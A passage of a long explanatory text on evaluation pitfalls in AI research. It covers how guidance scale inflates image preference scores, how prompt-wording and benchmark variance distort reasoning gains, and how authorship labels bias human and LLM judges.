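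### How guidance pushes an image towards the prompt

A diffusion model uses a neural network trained to estimate the random noise added to images. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, then repeatedly has the network estimate the noise in the current picture and removes part of it, often for about 50 steps.

Using the network's estimates as they are tends to give images that match the prompt only loosely. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed a remedy in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained a single network to estimate noise both with a description of the image and without one. At each step, the software runs the network both ways and combines the two estimates:

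ε = ε(no prompt) + ω × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ω is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the software uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1 it goes further in the same direction. Suppose the estimates at one point of the picture are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.26 with it. A scale of 5.5 gives 0.20 + 5.5 × 0.06 = 0.53, and a scale of 15 gives 1.10. (Ho and Salimans counted from 0 instead of 1, so their 4.5 is 5.5 here.)

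High guidance scales bring garish colours and artefacts. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) attributes the colours to the part of the guidance push that is parallel to the model's current estimate of the finished image. Adding this part multiplies all the estimate's values, like turning up the contrast. If the parallel part is 5% as large as the estimate, a scale of 5.5 multiplies the values by 1 + 4.5 × 0.05, or about 1.2, and a scale of 15 multiplies them by 1.7. When Sadat and colleagues applied only the parallel part, saturation rose but the images barely improved. The remaining part added detail without the excess colour. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found the same effect in a related guidance method, where the parallel part made up 50 to 60% of the size of the push.

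### Why preference scores rise with the scale

Researchers now often judge image generators with preference scores, which come from models trained to predict which of two images people will choose. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built one called PickScore. They ran a website where people typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one. They then further trained CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to give the chosen image the higher score. On new pairs, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. HPS v2 and ImageReward are similar scores trained on other collections of human choices.

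In *Guidance Matters* (2026), Xie, Shao and colleagues showed that such scores can keep rising while images deteriorate. They used Stable Diffusion XL to generate "An astronaut riding a horse" at guidance scales of 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. The HPS v2 score rose each time, from 31.45 to 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60, although the picture had begun to degrade. Across 100 prompts, HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIPScore (CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt) all rose with the scale. PickScore and AES, an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, did not follow this pattern.

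A higher scale changes both the colours and the match to the prompt, so they also tested colour alone by varying only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPS v2 rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the photographs, and so did ImageReward. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of image editing, likewise found that HPS v2 gives higher scores to images with bright light and vivid colours, whereas PickScore gives higher scores to dimmer, more muted ones.

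Some of this bias reflects real taste. Users of the *Pick-a-Pic* website usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3, and *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* cites research in which people liked more saturated colours as long as they were not too vivid. A higher score at scale 9 may therefore mean that users would be happier with the images. But they can get that improvement by changing one number, so a new method should have to beat the old one at the higher scale, whether or not the scores are biased.

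The best scale also depends on the model. According to *CFG-Ctrl* (2026), Flux-dev's main scores under standard guidance peaked at a scale of 2 and fell quickly above it.

### The effective guidance scale

To find the right setting for the comparison, Xie and colleagues calculate how much ordinary guidance a new method contains. Let Δ be the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, and let u be the new method's estimate minus the estimate without the prompt. Ordinary guidance always gives u = ωΔ. For any other method, u splits into a part parallel to Δ and a part at right angles to it:

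u = ω_e Δ + u⊥, where ω_e = (u · Δ) / (Δ · Δ)

The number ω_e is the effective guidance scale. Real estimates have many thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let the estimate without the prompt be (1, 2) and the one with it (4, 6), so Δ = (3, 4). A new method, advertised as running at a scale of 5.5, produces (21, 37), so u = (20, 35). Then:

- u · Δ = 20 × 3 + 35 × 4 = 200
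- Δ · Δ = 3² + 4² = 25
- ω_e = 200/25 = 8
- u⊥ = (20, 35) − 8 × (3, 4) = (−4, 3)

The parallel part has length 40 and the other part has length 5. At a scale of 5.5, ordinary guidance gives (17.5, 24), which is 13.5 units from the new method's estimate. At a scale of 8, it gives (25, 34), which is only 5 units away. Comparing the new method with ordinary guidance at 8 tests what the method adds, because most of its difference from ordinary guidance at 5.5 is extra strength.

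When a method alters the picture directly instead of the noise estimate, Xie and colleagues use two successive pictures to calculate the noise estimate that would have produced the change. They then average ω_e over all steps and run ordinary guidance at that constant scale as the matched-strength control.

Matching the average scale doesn't account for when guidance is applied, which can greatly affect the results. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) compared a constant scale of 4.14 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a schedule that applies guidance only at certain noise levels and averages 4.02. The FID, a statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, was 20.15 for the constant scale and 15.80 for the schedule, where lower is better. A new method could therefore beat its matched control just by applying ordinary guidance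 at better moments. Xie and colleagues had calculated the effective scale at every step, so they could have given the control the same schedule.

### Eight methods against the matched control

Xie and colleagues tested eight methods on Stable Diffusion XL, and some of them on three other models. Three of the methods, SAG, PAG and SEG, disturb the network's internal attention to get a worse estimate, then push away from it. FreeU amplifies certain features inside the network, and CFG++ changes the guidance formula. Z-Sampling takes a step, partly undoes it with weaker guidance and takes it again. Sadat and colleagues designed APG to prevent oversaturation. Xie and colleagues built the eighth method themselves as a decoy.

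The prompts came from four collections: 100 from Pick-a-Pic, 200 from DrawBench, 3,200 from the Human Preference Dataset (HPD) and 553 from GenEval. For the first three, each method has two win rates: how often its image scored higher than the image from ordinary guidance at the standard setting of 5.5, and how often it scored higher than the image from the matched control. The table gives the results for HPD, where the margin of error for a single win rate is below two percentage points. In each pair, the first figure is the win rate against the standard setting and the second is against the matched control. The last column averages HPS v2, ImageReward, AES, PickScore and CLIPScore.

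| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2 | PickScore | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.41 | 91% → 72% | 70% → 65% | 70% → 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.08 | 83% → 66% | 51% → 43% | 61% → 53% |
| SAG | 7.36 | 80% → 64% | 55% → 50% | 60% → 53% |
| PAG | 5.96 | 68% → 65% | 44% → 43% | 53% → 51% |
| SEG | 6.07 | 70% → 66% | 37% → 34% | 52% → 49% |
| Decoy | 8.31 | 67% → 47% | 55% → 50% | 56% → 48% |
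| FreeU | 7.38 | 63% → 50% | 26% → 21% | 47% → 42% |
| APG | 13.29 | 18% → 19% | 47% → 44% | 41% → 41% |

Extra strength accounts for much of the advantage of CFG++ and SAG. The win rate of CFG++ was 11 points above an even split against the standard setting, but only three points above it against its matched control. PAG and SEG have effective scales barely above 5.5, so little of their performance comes from extra strength, but on average they were hardly better than ordinary guidance to begin with.

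An average near 50% can hide strong disagreement between the scores. SEG won 66% of its matched comparisons on HPS v2 and 34% on PickScore. Five of the eight methods won at least 64% on HPS v2 after matching, so someone who trusted only that score would conclude that most of the methods work. Xie and colleagues conclude that most of them offer little beyond a higher scale, but that conclusion depends on giving five quite different scores equal weight.

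GenEval is a more objective test because it checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Ordinary guidance scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and 59.6% at 14.1, higher than any of the eight methods. Five methods scored below their matched controls. The other three were ahead by about one point or less, which is too little to be strong evidence with 553 prompts. *Images Talk Back* (2026), which introduces its own guidance method, tests rival methods in its appendix and reports a similar result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Adding PAG to ordinary guidance lowered the GenEval score at all six strengths tested, and the best of three SEG settings only equalled the score without SEG.

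Preference scores are calculated for one image at a time, so, like generative perplexity, they cannot detect a loss of diversity. Xie and colleagues tested ordinary guidance at a range of scales on another benchmark, OneIG-Bench, which measures both alignment and diversity. Raising the scale from 5.5 to 10 increased the alignment score from 0.564 to 0.594 and lowered the diversity score from 0.440 to 0.404. A method that matches ordinary guidance at a higher scale probably reduces diversity too, and a table of preference scores would not show the reduction.

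### A decoy that raises scores

The decoy, Transcendent Diffusion Guidance, shows how easily someone could publish a false improvement. It blanks a random half of the prompt's tokens and runs the network a third time on the weakened prompt. It then pushes the estimate away from those produced with the weakened prompt and with no prompt. *Guidance Matters* gives it a rationale that would suit a real method, which is that ordinary guidance can only move along a line between two estimates, while a third estimate allows movement within a plane.

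The formula also multiplies the guidance scale by an adjustable factor. With the settings for Stable Diffusion XL, the weight on the ordinary direction is 5.5 × 1.8 × 2.6/3.6, or 7.15, excluding any contribution from the weakened prompt. Xie and colleagues chose settings like these by searching a grid for the highest HPS v2 win rate against ordinary guidance, which stayed at 5.5. On HPD, the decoy then won 67% of HPS v2 comparisons against ordinary guidance and 47% against the matched control.

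Newer scores have the same problem. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a successor to HPS v2, and the image models its developers trained with it produced more natural colours. Under this score, the decoy won 59% of comparisons with the standard setting but 49% of those with the matched control.

Xie and colleagues state that the decoy doesn't improve images in practice, but their evidence comes from automatic scores and a few sample pictures. They report no human ratings of any method in the main text or the appendices. They have shown only that the decoy raises scores no more than a higher scale does.

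### Z-Sampling and its unusually weak control

Z-Sampling did best, with an average win rate of 62% against its matched control on HPD. Four of its developers also co-wrote *Guidance Matters*, including Zeke Xie, the paper's senior author. The paper discloses this link only through its reference list. The link is a reason to check the comparison closely, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

The control for Z-Sampling scored surprisingly badly. Each method had its own matched control, so the tables contain several runs of ordinary guidance at different scales. These are average scores on the Pick-a-Pic prompts:

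| Run | Scale | HPS v2 | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.51 (effective) | 29.31 | 1.037 | 7.776 |
| Ordinary guidance, control for Z-Sampling | 13.51 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 7.203 |
| Ordinary guidance, control for APG | 15.05 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 7.615 |
| Ordinary guidance, control for CFG++ | 8.91 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 7.612 |

Ordinary guidance at a scale of 13.51 scores well below the other two runs, though it should score close to them if scale were the only difference. The methods did not all use the same noise schedule, which may explain the gap. Z-Sampling's lead in average HPS v2 would have shrunk from 0.51 to 0.01 if it had been compared with APG's control instead of its own. The DrawBench averages show the same pattern, with 29.21 for Z-Sampling, 28.64 for its own control and 29.23 for APG's control. These tables also contain at least one mistake, because every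 average listed for HPD is identical to the one for Pick-a-Pic. The win rates therefore make Z-Sampling's advantage over strong guidance look much more certain than it is.

The two methods also used unequal computation. Both ran for 50 steps, but Z-Sampling repeated its zigzag at every step, which at least doubles the number of times the network must run compared with ordinary guidance. As with Entropix, a control should get the same amount of computation.

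Results from other models and measures are mixed. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Z-Sampling's average win rate on Pick-a-Pic fell from 79% to 61% after matching. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, its win rate against the standard setting was only 42%, so it showed no improvement. On 30,000 captions from the COCO photograph collection, its FID was 17.32, worse than the matched control's 14.21 and the standard setting's 13.56. However, FID may be unreliable here, because when Kirstain and colleagues compared nine models, the ranking by FID was almost the reverse of the ranking by human judges.

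### APG and scores that penalise its purpose

APG reduces the part of the guidance that oversaturates images, so people can use a high scale without garish colours. Because it keeps most of the push towards the prompt, its effective scale on HPD was 13.29. The matched comparison therefore compared it with ordinary guidance at 13.29, which produces vivid images that HPS v2 tends to score highly. APG won 19% of these comparisons on HPS v2 but 51% on AES. Matching the strength removes one unfair advantage but not a scorer's bias towards saturated colour, and Xie and colleagues accept that these scores can't show how good APG is.

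Their figures for APG are also hard to reconcile. On Pick-a-Pic, APG has a higher average HPS v2 score than ordinary guidance at 5.5 (28.70 against 28.51), yet it supposedly lost 80% of the individual comparisons. Both could be true if APG won rarely but by large margins. But the same mismatch appears on DrawBench, so an error in one of the tables seems at least as likely.

The original evidence for APG has the opposite weakness. Sadat and colleagues ran both methods on Stable Diffusion XL at a scale of 15. APG had a slightly better FID, 25.35 against 26.29, and average saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18. This is good evidence that APG repairs damage from a scale of 15. But as with min-p at high temperatures, users of the older method can avoid much of that damage by choosing a lower scale.

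### What human raters add

Backour and colleagues collected the kind of evidence that *Guidance Matters* lacks, though for a different question. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the best constant scale was 1.6 by FID and 11.5 by CLIP, while the model's published setting is 4.5. They showed people pairs of images made from the same prompt and starting noise, without saying which setting had produced which image. In 1,458 votes from 41 people, a scale of 4.14 did better than 2.4, which did better than 1.6. The ratings imply that 4.14 would beat 1.6 in about 73% of direct comparisons.

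People therefore preferred more guidance than the amount that gave the best FID. The study included no constant scale above 4.14, so it can't show at what point they would have found the guidance too strong, and HPS v2 may be unreliable at those higher scales. Testing CFG++ or Z-Sampling properly would take a similar blinded study that included ordinary guidance at several higher scales.

Human ratings have their own biases, which can carry over into preference scores. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces after telling them that all were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher for image quality. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found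 that attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five preference models, including PickScore and HPSv3. A guidance method that made faces prettier could therefore get higher ratings from both preference models and people without making images any more faithful to the prompt. Asking people to judge fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

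## Prompt tricks and reasoning gains measured again over many runs

Rewording a prompt is even easier than changing a sampler or a guidance scale. People have recommended being polite to language models, threatening them and offering them money. A social media post about tipping inspired tests in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) that added offers of $1 to $1,000 to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Studies of politeness have produced conflicting results. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) reported that rude prompts can lower performance and that moderate politeness usually works best, while *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reported better results on multiple-choice questions with rude prompts.

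### "Please" against "I order you"

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from the GPQA science test. Each model answered every question 100 times under each prompt wording, for a total of 19,800 answers per wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

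They then counted the questions that each model answered correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. Of the six comparisons between the two wordings, three for each model, only one was statistically significant. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in at least 51 runs was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please" than with "I order you". For GPT-4o, the same measure was 4.0 points higher with "I order you", but that difference could be due to chance.

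The effects on single questions were far larger. On one question, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other wording. If the wordings were equivalent, chance would make the largest of the 198 gaps about 20 points, so the biggest gaps are probably real.

They may have little to do with politeness, though. Meincke and colleagues used greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, any small change to the prompt can reverse their order and lead to a different answer. A useful control would be a neutral rewording, such as "Answer the question below". *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes software that similarly rewords benchmark questions without changing the correct answer. The software counts how often a model's answer changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

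This invented example shows how large effects on single questions can average to nothing:

| Question | Correct with "please" | Correct with "I order you" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | +60 |
| B | 20% | 80% | −60 |
| C | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| D | 45% | 65% | −20 |
| E | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Average | 57% | 57% | 0 |

Someone who tried only question A could run it a hundred times with each wording and publish every result, and others could reproduce the 60-point gain. The demonstration would be honest and repeatable, but it would still mislead anyone who applied the trick to other questions.

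Repeating one question doesn't help because the results vary in two ways. The effect of a wording differs between questions, and answers to the same question differ between runs. With n questions and m runs per wording on each, the standard error of the average effect is:

SE = √(σ_q²/n + σ_r²/(n × m))

Here σ_q is the standard deviation of the true effect between questions, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the difference between two single answers to the same question. If the model answers correctly half the time, σ_r is about 71 points. If σ_q is 20 points, running each wording a hundred times on one question gives a standard error of 21 points, while running each once on a hundred questions gives 7. More runs on the single question can't bring its standard error below 20 points.

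### Threats, tips and formatting

*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten runs of GPT-4o on 570 questions for each of several prompt tones. Average accuracy was 88.5% with very polite prompts, 88.6% with sycophantic ones and 88.7% with threatening ones. Single runs with very polite prompts ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%, so two runs in the same tone could differ by far more than these averages did. Someone who ran each tone once could have found very polite prompts 1.8 points more accurate than threatening ones, or 1.4 points less accurate.

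The third Prompting Science Report, also from 2025, tested offering models tips and threatening them. Neither generally had a significant effect on benchmark scores, although prompt variations again changed the results on individual questions.

The format of the prompt made a clearer difference in the first report. Telling GPT-4o how to format its answer raised the share of questions it got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right in at least 51 runs rose by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The instruction seems to have made answers more consistent without helping the model solve many more questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user will ask once or take a majority vote.

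### How far one benchmark score can move

Repeated runs have also changed conclusions about gains in reasoning. After OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, many groups trained small models to reason about mathematics. They often used reinforcement learning, in which software samples several answers to a problem, checks the final results and makes the rewarded answers more probable. Unlike a new prompt or sampler, this changes the model itself. But the measured gain depends on how well researchers measured the model before training, and that earlier score varies with the prompt and sampler settings.

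Many of these claims rest on very small tests. AIME'24 consists of 30 problems from an American school competition, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 50% chance on a typical problem, the standard error of one run is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points

If two models are each run once on a separate set of 30 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 13 points. A ten-point gain would therefore not be unusual even if the models were equally good.

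The 9 points of uncertainty come partly from which problems the test happens to contain, and repeating the same 30 problems with new seeds doesn't measure that part. Suppose a model always solves ten of them, never solves another ten and solves the rest half the time. Its average is 50%, and the standard deviation of its score between seeds is only 5.3 points. Averaging ten seeds reduces this to 1.7. The choice of problems still contributes about 7.5 points to the uncertainty about how the model would do on similar problems, and more seeds can't reduce that. When two models take the same test, much of the uncertainty from the choice of problems cancels out in the comparison, because a hard problem is usually hard for both.

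Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 seeds each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23, a 40-problem test. They call these figures standard deviations, but the figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviations in their main results for AIME'24 are all below 9 points.

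Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Low token limits also reduced scores by cutting off long answers. This matters when comparing published results, because the original evaluations used limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

Hardware also appeared to affect scores. One model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and another's by 6. Random seeds probably explain part of these differences. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as in most of the paper's experiments, chance alone would produce a gap of four to five points between the highest and lowest of five scores. The 8-point gap is fairly good evidence of a hardware effect, but the 6-point gap is weak evidence.

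### Gains that survived a common set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models again with the same software and hardware, choosing the best sampler settings for each (the question of equal tuning budgets applies here as it did to min-p). They averaged ten seeds for the AIME tests and three for MATH500. These are some of the results:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
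| **R1-Distill 1.5B, starting model** | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting model** | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, starting model** | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
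| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting model** | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| OpenThinker | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

The gains of 10 to 15 points that the developers of the Open-RS models had reported on several tests disappeared when measured again. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that among the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B by reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

Hochlehnert and colleagues' own figures are slightly more favorable to FastCuRL. It scored about as well as DeepScaleR on AIME'24 and MATH500, and its lead over the starting model on AIME'25 is just over two standard errors. They also argue that the improvements lie within the spread of the starting model's single runs. That test is too strict for averages. On AIME'24, single runs of the starting model have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, but an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5.

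Reinforcement learning improved models more when they had received less training beforehand. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH500 but almost nothing on AIME'25, a newer test. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to older benchmarks. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model, trained to follow requests, scored higher than Oat-Zero on MATH500, at 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero was the only model trained with reinforcement learning to beat its instruction-tuned counterpart by large margins on most tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues say it did so on all six benchmarks, but on Minerva it scored 31.6% against its counterpart's 34.9%.

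The most reliable gains came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. OpenThinker scored more than twice as high as its starting model on AIME'24 and more than three times as high on AIME'25. But its training solutions came from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show that imitation is a better training method when no stronger model is available.

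Ten seeds also measure only how one finished model performs. Training the same model again with another seed might produce a better or worse one, so a claim about a training method needs several training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates how many runs of each method are needed to detect a gain of Δ when scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. With a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the formula is:

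n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Few groups could afford to train a model that many times, so researchers can seldom establish small gains from reinforcement learning.

### Baselines scored too low

An understated score for the starting model can make training look more effective than it was, however many seeds researchers use. In a 2025 blog post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. They found that most reported much lower scores for their starting models than other sources did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Prabhu also co-supervised *A Sober Look*, which supplied some of the higher baselines.

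One of the seven came from *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. The model's MATH500 score still rose. They measured a score of 49.4% before training, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table recalculates the gains from the June 2025 version of the paper.

| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
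|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Chosen incorrect answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random half of answers | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Answer in the requested format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column may understate the gain from training, because it compares scores from two different set-ups. A commenter on the post pointed out that a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues replied that, to their knowledge, none of the papers' trained models had been released, so they could not retest them. They also cited two other papers that reported scores of 63.6% and 64.8% for the starting model. The commenter had at first read the post as saying that the criticised papers were probably wrong, but later concluded that they provided insufficient evidence, which seems the right conclusion from the post alone.

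*A Sober Look* tested some other models with the same set-up before and after training, so the commenter's objection does not apply to those results. Three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained between 12 and 15 points on MATH500. Training with correct answers can therefore produce a real gain, though much smaller than the 29 points measured from the low baseline.

### A nonsense prompt as a control

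Shao and colleagues investigated the effect of the prompt itself by testing the untrained model with five prompts, including one made of "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text.

| Prompt | MATH500 accuracy | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
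| Lorem ipsum | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The nonsense prompt raised accuracy by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that other randomly picked prompts did not always help. Formatting doesn't explain the whole effect, because the prompt that produced the most readable answers didn't have the highest accuracy.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* claims that its training results were robust across prompts. With three of the five prompts, the models started at different scores but ended at similar ones after training. This supports the claim that training has an effect, but it also means that the size of the gain depended heavily on the starting prompt.

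Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the habit Qwen's mathematics models have of writing Python code as they reason, although they can't run it. Before training, 65% of answers contained code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. But if accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added only about 8 points, and even 100% would have added less than 12, so something else must have contributed to the 21-point gain. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding the model for avoiding repetition also helped, so shorter loops of repeated text may explain part of the gain.

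In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues keep the 21.4-point result but interpret it more cautiously. They now trace it to a limit that the training algorithm places on each update, which can strengthen the model's existing behaviors even when rewards are random. They warn that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The result itself is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which training with random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes hurt performance.

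Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this kind of training can activate shortcuts to answers the model has already seen. The results on AIME'25 fit that account. Its problems were written after the models' training data ended, and rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on them by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### One training example and the cost of formatting

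Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), made a claim that sounds almost as unlikely. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% on MATH500 before training and 73.6% after training on a single problem, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

The October 2025 version includes a control that separates formatting from reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for any answer the software could read, correct or not. This alone raised the score to 65.0%, so 29.0 points of the 37.6-point gain required no information about correct answers. The remaining 8.6 points are the better estimate of what the single problem added. Across six benchmarks, the average rose from 17.6% to 28.7% with the format reward and to 35.7% with the single problem, a difference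 of 7.0 points.

This smaller gain looks real for the models they tested, but its exact size is uncertain. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 20 training steps and reported the copy with the best average on the six benchmarks. Selecting a copy with the same benchmarks used for the final score tends to inflate that score. Even saving the untrained model at a different numerical precision changed its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%.

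How much training on one problem helps also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 46.4%. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicting results to how well a model already matches the task. Someone who trained only Qwen's base mathematics model would have seen a large gain, but another prompt or a formatting reward could have produced most of it.

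## How knowing the source changes a judge's verdict

Comparisons of stories or pictures usually depend on somebody's preference, which can change even when the outputs stay the same. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how much preference changes when only the author's name is changed.

### The same passages under different labels

Haverals and Martin took 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles, with a one-line instruction for each. Judges saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the named style. The judges were 556 people, who compared five pairs each, and 13 language models.

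One group of judges saw the passages labeled only A and B, a second saw them correctly labeled Queneau and GPT-4, and a third saw those two names swapped. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Reversal changes both labels at once, so labelled choices differ from blind ones by about half as much, or six to eight points for people and 15 to 20 for models.

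The effect measured in human judges may partly reflect respect for a famous writer, since the label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the test, only on the model judges, with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with a label crediting "an award-winning AI". The effect was about as large both times.

The reasons the models gave also changed with the labels. Wright's version of the Cockney exercise spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's relies on slang. When the labels were correct, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 judgements and praised Wright's spelling as a serious attempt at the accent. When the labels were swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and one called Wright's "nearly incomprehensible". Asking an LLM judge to explain its verdict therefore does little to stop a label from swaying it.

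A second experiment had 14 models judge passages written by all 14. In 5,846 cases, the same model judged the same two passages under correct and reversed labels, and it changed its choice 32.5% of the time. The overall shift towards the passage labelled human was 25.8 points, which implies that about nine in ten of those changes went in that direction.

People seemed to resist the label when they could check the text against a rule. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. People chose that attempt in 12 of 31 judgements when it was correctly labelled and in 6 of 33 when it was labelled as human-written, though the numbers are small enough that the drop could be chance. Model judges chose it more often under the false label, in 23 of 36 judgements compared with 11 of 38 under the correct one, and some praised it for avoiding the letter "e".

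Haverals and Martin also cite experiments in which people thought less of the same music, pictures or news articles when they believed a machine had made them. Readers can seldom tell whether writing is better by checking it letter by letter against a rule, so this bias can fully affect how they judge a claim that a sampler improves stories.

### Judges who hope for a result

Haverals and Martin's participants had no stake in the outcome, unlike a developer who has spent months on a sampler or a user who has just recommended it to friends. The experiment doesn't measure how much hoping for a good result would add to the bias, but even a stranger's bias is large by the standards of this field. If two samplers are equally good and knowing the source adds seven points to the new one's win rate, it will win 57% of comparisons, slightly more than min-p's best win rate against basic sampling.

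Collecting more judgements doesn't average out the bias from knowing the source, because the bias pushes every judgement the same way. It only makes the false result look more certain. With 700 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.7 points, so a 57% preference for the new model already looks like a clear improvement. With 7,000, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

A developer's hope for improvement can also affect decisions made before anyone gives a rating, such as which outputs to discard as broken, whether an answer counts as correct, and when to stop collecting data. A developer who knows which outputs came from the new model can be a little more forgiving of them each time without noticing. Schaeffer and colleagues faced the opposite temptation when they reclassified the min-p raters' comments, which was to read them as less favorable to min-p.

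Labels affect LLM judges' verdicts enough to be a reason to blind these judges too, even though they have no careers at stake. A prompt that labels one story "baseline" and the other "our method" may bias the verdict, though Haverals and Martin tested only labels for human and machine authorship.

### How an output gives away its source

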